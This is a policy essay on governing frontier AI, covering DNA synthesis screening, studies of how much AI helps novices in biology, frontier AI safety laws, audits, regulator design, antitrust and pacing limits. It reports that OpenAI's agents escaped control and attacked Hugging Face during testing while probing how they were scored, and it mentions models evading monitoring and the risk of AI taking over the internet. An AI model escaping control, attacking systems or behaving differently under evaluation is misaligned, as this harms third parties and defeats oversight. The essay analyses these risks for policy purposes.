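Recovering from a biological attack is much harder than recovering from a cyberattack. A software company can sometimes write a patch in days and send it to millions of computers overnight. The first widely authorised Covid-19 vaccines took about eleven months from the publication of the virus's genome, and that was exceptionally fast. Early detection of outbreaks, stocks of protective equipment and better ventilation would reduce deaths from both attacks and natural diseases, but they could not undo an attack.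 Preventing a biological attack is therefore worth more than preventing most cyberattacks.

### Who checks orders for DNA?

Laboratories routinely order custom-made DNA from specialist companies. Companies that screen orders compare each one with a database of genetic sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins. If an order matches, staff check who the customer is and whether they have a legitimate reason for it. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group that estimates its share of the market at about 80 percent, have screened orders this way voluntarily since 2009.

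Voluntary screening is weak because an attacker needs only one supplier that does not screen. The checks can also fail at suppliers that do. In 2024, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported that 36 of 38 suppliers had filled test orders for disguised pieces of the 1918 influenza virus. In October 2025, a team led by Microsoft reported that AI could redesign harmful proteins so that screening software missed many of them. The team worked with suppliers on an update, which caught about 97 percent of the designs most likely to work. Screening software therefore needs regular updates, and a legal duty to screen should require them.

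At the start of 2026, American suppliers still had no general legal duty to screen. A 2024 federal framework would instead have required federally funded researchers to buy from suppliers that screened. In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, but the deadline passed without a new version. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced a bill in early 2026 to regulate the suppliers directly. Britain had voluntary guidance, and the European Commission had proposed mandatory checks in December 2025 as part of a biotechnology law.

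A terrorist is unlikely to hold a federal research grant, so a rule for federally funded buyers leaves a gap that a rule for suppliers would close. The supplier rule would be a modest change, because the companies already know how to screen and many of them do. It would also work whether the customer had consulted a chatbot or a textbook. Of the measures available against biological misuse, it has the best case for immediate legislation.

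### How much does AI help beginners?

If AI gives beginners little practical help, mandatory screening might be enough. The best direct test so far is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a trial by the research group Active Site. It randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use the internet either with or without AI models. Over eight weeks, they attempted harmless laboratory tasks that stood in for steps in making a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it.

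So few people finished the trial that it could easily have missed a real effect of AI. The AI group had a higher success rate in four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a reduction of about a quarter) to 2.62 (more than double).

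AI gave much more help with work on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), researchers from the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio gave beginners difficult biology problems and, for some tasks, many hours to solve them. Those with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four sets of problems that experts had also tried. Nine in ten said the models' safeguards caused them little difficulty.

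In 2025, Anthropic gave participants up to two days to write plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those using Claude Opus 4 scored 63 percent on average, compared with 25 percent for those without it. Anthropic could not rule out a serious risk, so it released the model with stricter safeguards.

The studies suggest that in 2025 AI helped beginners much more with knowledge and planning than with laboratory work, which supports Kapoor and Narayanan's emphasis on the physical steps. But newer models have since overtaken those tested in all three studies, and the laboratory trial measured the skill most likely to improve as models learn to guide people through practical work. It would be risky to treat its result as a lasting limit. None of the studies tested how much AI helps a trained biologist, who already has the practical skills that beginners lack.

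The case for limits on models is stronger in biology than in cybersecurity. Wide access helps defenders less in biology, because few of them need detailed help with dangerous pathogens, whereas every software company needs to find flaws in its own software. A developer could make its model refuse requests for such help from the public and give verified laboratories fuller access, much as Anthropic did with Mythos.

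Open-weight models need a different kind of limit, since users can remove a model's tendency to refuse. Developers can leave dangerous material out of the training data, and researchers at the non-profit EleutherAI and the AI Security Institute found in 2025 that models trained this way resisted extensive attempts to teach them the missing knowledge. The protection is incomplete, because such a model can still use dangerous information that someone includes in a prompt. Developers also have to find any dangerous ability before release, because they cannot recall an open-weight model afterwards.

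## What do the new laws for frontier developers add, and is a new regulator needed?

Developers of open-weight models have to find any dangerous abilities before release, but until recently no American statute required any developer to look for them. California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws for frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, and the European Union has its own rules. These laws mainly help governments learn what developers know about the dangers. They do less to let anyone verify that information, and the state laws don't give any official the power to block a release.

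### Learning about a danger before it causes harm

California had to issue subpoenas after the attack on Hugging Face to learn that OpenAI had lost control of its agents more than 80 times. Under SB 53, in force since January 2026, the state should get some of this information earlier. The law covers any company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, but most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million.

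These larger companies must publish a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks and protect their models from theft (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*, 2026). Under the statute, a risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The incident must result from a model helping to make a weapon, carrying out a serious crime such as a cyberattack by itself, or escaping control. Large developers must also send the state's emergency services office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. These summaries are normally due every three months (Morrison Foerster, *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation*, 2025). They can cover models that a company never sells, which fall outside product liability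 law.

SB 53 requires companies to make safety promises and penalises them if they break those promises, but it does not set a level of safety. Because the promises are mandatory, the law partly fixes a weakness of deception suits, which a company can avoid by promising less. But a company can still write its promises vaguely. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released a coding model without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work alone for long periods, and that the framework's wording had been ambiguous.

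The duty to report incidents is narrow. Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. But loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone or causes catastrophic harm. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls can also count, but only if this happens outside tests designed to provoke it and shows that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased. The Hugging Face attack injured nobody, so OpenAI could have argued that it did not have to report it.

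A shorter deadline would not solve this problem. If the law had covered the escapes that OpenAI saw in late May, a report within 15 days would have reached the state about four weeks before the July attack, and a report within 72 hours nearly six weeks before. Either would have given officials time to ask questions. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on the July version of a federal bill called the FRONTIER Act, notes that three of the bill's four triggers for a report required no harm. Triggers like these would help more than the bill's 72-hour deadline.

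In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which the company had lobbied against in 2025. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, OpenAI wanted the law to require developers to monitor new models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to tighten cybersecurity throughout development.

SB 53 also protects employees who work on these risks if they warn the authorities about a catastrophic danger, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to report concerns internally. Ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal conduct, so they may not protect an engineer who thinks a model is dangerous but can't name a law the company has broken.

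### What each law requires

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred releases that posed certain risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). The final version, signed in March 2026, is weaker and much closer to California's law, SB 53. But it lets an office inside the state's financial regulator make rules, as the law firm Wiley explains in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). California's legislators removed a similar rulemaking power from SB 53, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, so the state's technology department can only recommend new definitions to them.

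Illinois's SB 315 adds a requirement for outside audits. Some of the law's duties, including whistleblower protection, begin in January 2027, while the duties to publish a framework and undergo audits begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

The EU's AI Act covers more models. Companies that offer any general-purpose model must document it, give information to businesses that build on it, and meet the duties on copyright and training data. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, poses a "systemic risk". Its developer must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must also reduce the risks it finds, secure the model and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice describes how to comply. Most of the largest developers signed it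 in 2025, but Meta refused.

| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, audits from 2028 | August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |
| Main threshold | 10^26 operations and $500 million revenue | Similar to California | Similar to California | 10^25 operations for the strictest duties |
| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Report within 72 hours | Report to the state | Report without undue delay |
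| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes | No |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher |

California's maximum fine for one violation is $1 million, which is less than 20 minutes of sales for a company that sells $30 billion a year. A state could fine a company for several violations, but penalties of this size will not by themselves change a decision about a major release. The laws may matter more as a source of evidence in private lawsuits. Only state attorneys general can enforce the three state laws, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, but an injured person suing for negligence could still show the jury that the developer had ignored its own published framework.

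So far, governments have requested information more often than they have imposed penalties. No fine under SB 53 seems to have become public, and the two claims on the front page of California's complaint against OpenAI rest on older laws. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* reports that 15 states jointly demanded answers about the July attack. The EU's AI Office has sent formal requests for information but has not announced a fine. New York has opened registration for large developers, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). California must begin publishing anonymised annual incident reports by January 2027, as Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* notes. If the first report contains almost no incidents, the narrow definition of an incident will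 be a likely reason.

Supporters of these laws see them as a way to gather evidence for later ones. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes the dilemma that governments may lock in bad rules if they act early and may leave people exposed to serious risks if they wait. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that usually favours light regulation, also thinks mandatory transparency is the right place to start. The R Street Institute's *AI Policy Contagion* calls such mandates misguided and objects to their spread from state to state. Its objection to a patchwork of state laws is weaker for frontier models than for other uses of AI, because the three laws are alike. Davis Wright Tremaine regards them as a national standard in practice, since the largest developers operate in all three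 states.

### Checking what developers report

No American official has the right to walk into an AI company and demand its records, as a bank examiner can at a bank. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that California has no systematic way to verify compliance with the law and must rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The advocacy group quotes Governor Gavin Newsom, who signed the law, as saying it "does a little, not enough".

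Illinois will require large developers to pay an independent auditor to check each year whether they followed their own frameworks, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). The audit should catch a company that promised a test and skipped it, but it will not catch one that promised too little. For example, a framework might commit a developer to testing whether each model can help someone make biological weapons, without specifying which result would delay a release. The developer could run the test, get an alarming result, release the model anyway and still pass its audit.

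The European Commission has stronger powers. If a developer's documents are not enough to judge whether it has complied, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, and can demand access to the model and its source code. But the office has only a small evaluation unit.

Some companies have meanwhile given outside evaluators access voluntarily. On 15 October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic announced that six staff of METR, the non-profit that investigated the Hugging Face attack, would get access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners who work permanently inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions, and it gives its other evaluators less access and less freedom to publish. A month later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), OpenAI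 announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

These arrangements could reveal what the state laws miss, such as an escape that hurt nobody. They also give assessors practice they will need for the Illinois audits. But the assessors have less power than bank examiners, who can order a bank to fix a problem and whom the bank cannot ask to leave. An assessor who depends on a company's permission also has a reason to be tactful, as METR admitted about its report on the July attack. In a letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups argued that companies decide how far such commitments go, and called for mandatory independent audits.

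The White House's AI task force, the SI Force, gave frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). A deadline set by a task force is easier to withdraw than a statute, and an auditor is useful only if it has enough access to the developer. Auditing firms may also lose their independence from the AI companies they audit, and the July version of the FRONTIER Act required Congress's own auditors to report on this every year.

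### Stopping a release

Courts can order a company to stop a dangerous activity, but someone has to sue first. The state laws do not change this. The European Commission can require a developer to reduce a serious risk, and can restrict, withdraw or recall its model. It has not yet publicly used these powers.

The US government already influences model releases, though no law sets out how. A June 2026 executive order created a voluntary framework for reviewing models before release. In August, five Democratic senators complained of the government's "haphazard" responses to models from Anthropic and OpenAI (Office of Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand, *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). Members of Congress from both parties also asked what evidence and standards supported a decision to apply export controls to frontier AI (Office of Rep.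 Liccardo).

These complaints weaken a common argument that requiring approval before release would give officials too much power. Officials already have some of that power, and a statute could limit it by requiring them to publish their tests, give reasons, meet deadlines and defend their decisions in court.

As of early December 2026, Congress had three serious proposals to regulate frontier AI, and none had become law. Each would create a regulator inside the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

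| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan, a Democrat | Sen. Adam Schiff, a Democrat | Two House Democrats and one Republican |
| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside companies |
| Control over releases | Government can block dangerous models | Every advanced model needs approval | Models must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block them |
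| Other features | No binding federal safety standards | A full licensing system | Liability for a model's unintended actions against third parties, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

Hashim and colleagues, who write for the AI policy newsletter Transformer, consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest. It is the only one that would address the main weakness of voluntary access by putting government staff inside the companies. But most of its measures would not begin until 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it in June 2027, they would begin in December 2028, nearly two and a half years after the Hugging Face attack. The Commerce Secretary would get emergency power to halt a model almost as soon as the act passed, but any early use of that power would come before most of the testing system existed.

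Earlier proposals show how quickly the politics changed. In 2025, senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed compulsory testing at the Energy Department, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. OpenAI's plan of June 2026 would have copied the state laws into federal law and overridden the states, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) explains. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) describes a Senate draft that would have let the government block models and would also have overridden state laws. By December, the three main bills still included the power to block models but no longer overrode state laws.

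Anthropic circulated its own draft bill, which leaked in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the bill might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. Whatever the bill's merits, developers' general support for regulation is weak evidence of which powers they would accept.

It is uncertain whether Congress will pass the pending AI bills. Eleven cleared House committees in the summer of 2026, but none had reached a vote of the full House by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Sponsors will have to reintroduce any unfinished bills in the new Congress.

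### The case for and against a new agency

The main argument for a single regulator is that few people know how to test a frontier model. If the medicines regulator, the bank regulators and the road safety regulator each tried to hire a team, they would compete with one another and with companies that pay far more. One central team could test a model for general weaknesses and share the results with all these regulators, and it could do this without the power to block releases.

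A stronger argument for new legal powers is that some dangers arise before a model is put to any particular use. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, no bank, hospital or carmaker was using the model, so no sector regulator was responsible. Unlike California's suit, a frontier regulator could act before an attack and cover every developer.

Opponents of a new regulator worry that the industry would control it. The pool of experts is small, as the careers of people who worked on *Trust but Verify* show. One member of its writing group has since joined Anthropic, another now works for the California office that receives incident reports, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. Staff who expect to work for a developer later may hesitate to block its product, although moving between jobs is not itself evidence of bias. Waiting periods before such moves would help, but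 a regulator needs people who understand the companies, and waiting periods would make them harder to recruit.

Politicians could control the regulator too. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary would have appointed the regulator's head without Senate confirmation, according to *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*. A secretary who could also replace that official at will could press for approval of a friendly company's model and delay of a critic's. Fixed terms and Senate confirmation would reduce this danger, and neither requires a separate agency.

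Regulation can also protect large companies from new competitors. OpenAI has said its own new safeguards cause "great cost and delays to frontier research". An expert who spoke to Quiroz-Gutierrez suggested that rules requiring such safeguards could help OpenAI keep its lead, because smaller rivals might not be able to afford them. The $500 million revenue threshold exempts most start-ups from the heaviest duties, but it also exempts a company that has raised billions and sold nothing, however dangerous the model it is training. A threshold based on spending on computation would identify such a company better than one based on revenue.

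Duplication is the easiest of these problems to limit. Congress could make the new regulator responsible for dangerous abilities and security during development, and leave medical advice, lending and hiring to the agencies that already oversee them. That way, a hospital would not need two approvals for the same diagnostic tool.

Legislators have mostly avoided creating free-standing agencies. California has reports sent to an emergency services office, New York put its new office inside a financial regulator, and all three federal proposals use the Commerce Department. This is probably the better choice for now, because a new office in an existing department can start sooner, and its powers matter more than whether it is a separate agency. The disadvantage is that the department may have other priorities. The Commerce Department exists largely to promote American business, which is a reason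 to protect the office's independence by law.

### Can anyone measure whether a model is safe?

Supporters of requiring approval before release often point to medicines, aircraft and nuclear power. Regulators in those fields can refuse permission because they have ways to measure danger.

A drug company gives its product to some patients and not others, then compares the results. Aircraft engineers have to show that a failure that would destroy the plane is extremely improbable, which in practice means less than a one-in-a-billion chance per hour of flight. They can estimate this by combining the failure rates of separately tested parts. Nuclear engineers do something similar with pumps, valves and power supplies, and American regulators use one case of core damage in 10,000 reactor-years as a benchmark.

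Nobody can do this for a frontier model. It has no separate parts with known failure rates, and nobody has a list of the situations it will meet. A test can show that a model has a dangerous ability. A model that breaks into a copy of a company's network can probably break into a real one. But if it fails, the testers may have given it poor instructions or too little time. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to find out how OpenAI would score them.

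Aviation also shows what can go wrong when a regulator relies on a company's experts. Boeing employees did much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX on the government's behalf, and the company did not fully explain a new flight-control system to officials. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. An AI regulator that relied on developers for both the tests and the results would be in a weaker position, because aviation already had mature tests.

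Imperfect tests can still be worth using if the harm they prevent is large enough. Suppose a regulator reviews 1,000 models, 20 of which are dangerous, with a test that catches 80 percent of the dangerous models but also wrongly stops 10 percent of the safe ones. It would stop 16 dangerous models and 98 safe ones. If each wrongful delay cost $100 million, the total would be $9.8 billion. Leaving aside the cost of the tests, the reviews would be worth it only if the dangerous models they stopped would have done more than about $610 million of harm each, on average.

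The numbers are invented, but the reasoning supports giving a regulator a narrow power to stop models that could help cause a catastrophe, while leaving bad travel advice to consumer law. The regulator should not certify models as "safe", because four of the models that passed this test were dangerous and users might trust the certificate.

A regulator can impose some useful requirements without measuring the model. Laboratories that study dangerous viruses must have sealed rooms, filtered air and trained staff, and inspectors can check these things without predicting what each virus would do. An AI regulator could similarly require that, before testing how well its agents hack, a developer cut off their internet access, set up continuous monitoring and make sure it can shut them down. Engineers understand network security much better than they understand why a model misbehaves. Such a rule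 would also apply before release, which is when the Hugging Face attack happened. A power to block releases might have come too late.

### Rules for models, or for companies?

Most of the new laws identify dangerous models by the computation used to train them. This is easy to measure, but as training methods improve, the same ability takes less computation. If it takes a third as much each year, an ability that required 10^26 operations in 2026 would require about 4 × 10^24 in 2029, which is below both the European and American thresholds. New York's office may be able to adjust more quickly than California, where the legislature has to act on any recommendation.

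A model can also become more dangerous after a regulator has tested it, if its developer trains it further, gives it new tools or lets it work on a problem for longer. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) shows that the July version of the FRONTIER Act counted later "substantial" modifications towards the 10^26 operations. That would cover retraining that used a lot of computing power, but not a change that removed a model's safeguards with very little, or another company's software that made the model better at hacking.

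Agents are also hard to test because a group of them may do things that one cannot. Testing one agent alone could not have revealed how the agents that attacked Hugging Face would cooperate. Evaluators would have to test many agents together, with the tools and permissions they would have in deployment, and repeat the tests after important changes.

For these reasons, it makes sense to place more duties on the company as a whole and tie fewer to individual models. California already does this through its frameworks and quarterly summaries, which require a developer to manage the risks of everything it builds. A company-wide duty to contain experiments, keep records and report escapes would apply to any model, however many copies were running. It would not help with an open-weight model that other people improve after its release.

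## What can be done about risks that no single company or country controls?

A national regulator can make its own country's developers more careful, but it cannot remove the competitive pressure they put on one another. A company that spends three more months testing a model may lose customers to a rival that does not, and a government that slows its own companies may let another country take the lead.

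### Why rivals race

Suppose two developers, A and B, each decide whether to take their time or hurry. At the same pace, each earns $10 billion a year. A developer that hurries alone takes $5 billion of its rival's sales. But every developer that hurries makes a serious accident more likely, and since an accident would hurt the whole industry, this costs both companies an expected $3 billion a year. Their yearly profits, with A's first, are:

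| | B takes its time | B hurries |
|---|---|---|
| A takes its time | $10 billion, $10 billion | $2 billion, $12 billion |
| A hurries | $12 billion, $2 billion | $4 billion, $4 billion |

A and B each earn $2 billion more by hurrying, whatever the other does. So both hurry and earn $4 billion each, although both would prefer the $10 billion. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

If hurrying cost a company more than $5 billion a year in expected losses from accidents, it would slow down without any agreement. Developers sometimes do slow down on their own. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). In late November, Anthropic delayed the start of training for its next model by six weeks (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's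 Loss Curve*). But a pause of a few weeks costs a company far less than falling behind for years.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks competition can also make companies more careful. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking recruits who joined because of a particular safety practice to tell the companies they had turned down why. He says those companies then usually become more interested in the practice. In the example, this would shrink the $5 billion prize for hurrying. Amodei still wants legal limits on the pace, so he evidently does not expect this effect to be enough.

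Lawsuits could in principle also persuade a developer to stop hurrying, if it expected hurrying to cost it more than $2 billion a year in damages. But courts make a company pay only for harm that someone can trace to it. Weil, who wants liability to be the centre of AI governance, gives the example of a developer that publishes details of how it trained a model. Slower rivals catch up, and the leading companies respond by taking less care. If one of their models then hurts someone, he thinks it would be neither fair nor practical to make the developer that published the details pay.

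Suppose developer A's decision to hurry adds $1 billion a year of expected harm from its own models and $5 billion from developer B's. A can expect to pay only the $1 billion, so hurrying is still worth it to A. B should pay for the harm from its own models, but it may not have the money if that harm is catastrophic. Weil adds that if only one country made developers strongly liable, development could move to another.

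A promise by companies A and B to slow down could hold if each could check on the other. If A cheated, it would gain $2 billion a year until B noticed, then lose $6 billion a year once B sped up too. Cheating would therefore be a bad bet if B noticed within months. But the companies would first need to make an agreement, which competition law may forbid.

### May competitors agree to slow down?

The Sherman Act, America's main competition statute, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between rivals, such as price-fixing, as illegal whatever their effects. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", which requires the claimant to show that the agreement harms competition. The companies can respond that it also helps competition, for example by making their products work together. The claimant can still win by showing that a less restrictive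 agreement would have achieved the same benefit.

A joint slowdown would be hard to defend under the rule of reason, because its main benefit is safety. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), an engineers' society had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence, because courts applying the rule consider how an agreement affects competition, not whether competition is good for the public. AI developers could reply that customers buy more of a product they trust. That argument is plausible for a shared safety test, but much less so for an agreement to delay better models.

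The Sherman Act's ban covers agreements, so a company may slow down alone and hope that others follow. Public statements can make it harder to tell whether companies acted alone or agreed. In September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI for allegedly agreeing to slow AI development. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that they built the complaint from the companies' own public statements. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver, and OpenAI's Sam Altman had said his company would not wait for one. The alleged victims include paying subscribers, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Scripps News, 2026). Similar behaviour by rivals does not prove an agreement, so the consumers will need other evidence. But successful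 antitrust claimants receive three times their losses, and that risk could lead a company's lawyers to veto even harmless safety talks.

Companies that want to cooperate have several safer routes:

- They can write technical standards through an open standards body, which courts judge under the rule of reason. This suits a common test or a rule for containing experiments, but not a date before which nobody may release a model.
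- They can describe their plan to the Justice Department and ask for a "business review letter", which states whether officials currently intend to challenge it. The letter does not stop consumers from suing.
- They can join a voluntary agreement that the government sponsors and supervises under the Defense Production Act, which gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. The government used this power for medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic.
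- They can ask Congress for an exemption.

In autumn 2026, AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request a ruse and suggested another structure for safety talks.

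The White House preferred a voluntary accord, which President Trump and six AI companies signed at the end of September. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." An accord on those terms does little to address a race between AI developers.

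Most of the competition experts surveyed for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an antitrust exemption but thought official guidance would help. One recalled that industries have often used safety as an excuse for standards that kept competitors out. In the 1980s, for example, makers of steel conduit for electrical wiring packed a standards meeting with supporters to vote down a plastic alternative. Another expert feared that if officials could weigh safety against competition, they would soon weigh other political goals too. The Chamber, a business lobby, quotes the experts anonymously and gives no count, so the survey is only a rough guide to opinion.

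The experts' preference for guidance makes sense for sharing research or agreeing on tests. It is less convincing for a real slowdown, because guidance does not bind courts and claimants could still cite the engineers' case. One panellist suggested the simpler solution of regulating AI development directly. If the government orders each developer to respect the same limit, the companies have not made an agreement with each other, so they do not need an exemption.

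### Can perplexity work as a speed limit?

Any limit on the pace of AI development needs a way to measure that pace. Amodei, who called for such limits in September, worries in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI is now helping to build its own successors, and that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet. He does not want to stop training, but he argues that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. He thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones.

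On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Each company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing a limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they present this as a way to keep building smarter AI without giving up human control. Constantin points out that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

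Their suggested yardstick is perplexity, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed a week earlier, as Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reported. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads part of a text and gives a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. If the *N* tokens that really do come next had probabilities *p₁* to *pₙ*, the model's average "loss" is

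*L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / N*,

and its perplexity is *e* to the power *L*. A model that always gives the correct token a 25 percent chance has a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely tokens. At 50 percent, its perplexity is 2. Better models have lower scores.

Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that perplexity has remained a good measure of progress as models have improved, while many benchmarks have become obsolete. But developers measure perplexity after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that it does not reflect the later stage of reinforcement learning, which teaches the model to solve problems and write code.

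Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his reply on 4 December. Its best evidence comes from OpenAI's models. GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss (0.904 and 0.902) but scored 127 and 149 on Anthropic's version of a general capability index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, 0.876, and scored 137. A rule against any model with a loss below 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, even though o3 is more capable.

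A developer could also manipulate the score by changing the training set-up or the format of the test, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's reply. To stay within a limit, a company would want its model to look worse at prediction than it is, so it could, for instance, train the model less on the kind of writing in the test and more on code. A limit might also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could be more dangerous. According to Lorica, Anthropic also warns that companies could spend the waiting time finding better training methods.

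A more basic obstacle is that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so nobody can compare Anthropic's scores with OpenAI's. A common limit would require the same test for every company, run by an independent body on text that developers had not seen.

Kaplan would combine three other measures: a model's capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These relate more directly to the dangers but are harder to measure. METR, the evaluator that investigated the Hugging Face attack, finds that the abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to test (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

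METR has also tried to assess from inside Anthropic how much AI is accelerating the company's research. METR could state its main conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. That concern is fair, since publishing the evidence for a slowdown could speed up the race, and it is a good reason to give the evidence to government inspectors with a duty of confidentiality. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* does give the public some figures on the share of research that AI performs, the oversight of the company's AI agents and the company's allocation of computing power.

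### What could international inspectors check?

A limit that applied only in the United States would leave Chinese developers free to overtake American ones. Other dangerous industries have international bodies, but these differ greatly in what they can verify.

| Body | What it checks | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| International Atomic Energy Agency | Whether countries' nuclear material is where they declared it, using measurements, seals, cameras and samples | Secret sites, such as those Iraq hid before 1991 |
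| International Civil Aviation Organization | Whether each country's aviation authority applies common safety standards | It cannot ground an aircraft, though other countries can refuse unsafe airlines |
| Financial Stability Board | Whether member countries have adopted agreed financial rules | It has no legal power over banks or governments |

Advanced chips are AI's closest equivalent to the scarce material that nuclear inspectors track. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to chips and chipmaking tools the "most significant, controllable factor" in whether China catches up. Only a few companies can make these chips, so inspectors could register each chip at the factory and later check that it was still in the declared data centre. The largest data centres are also easy to find because they use so much electricity and cooling.

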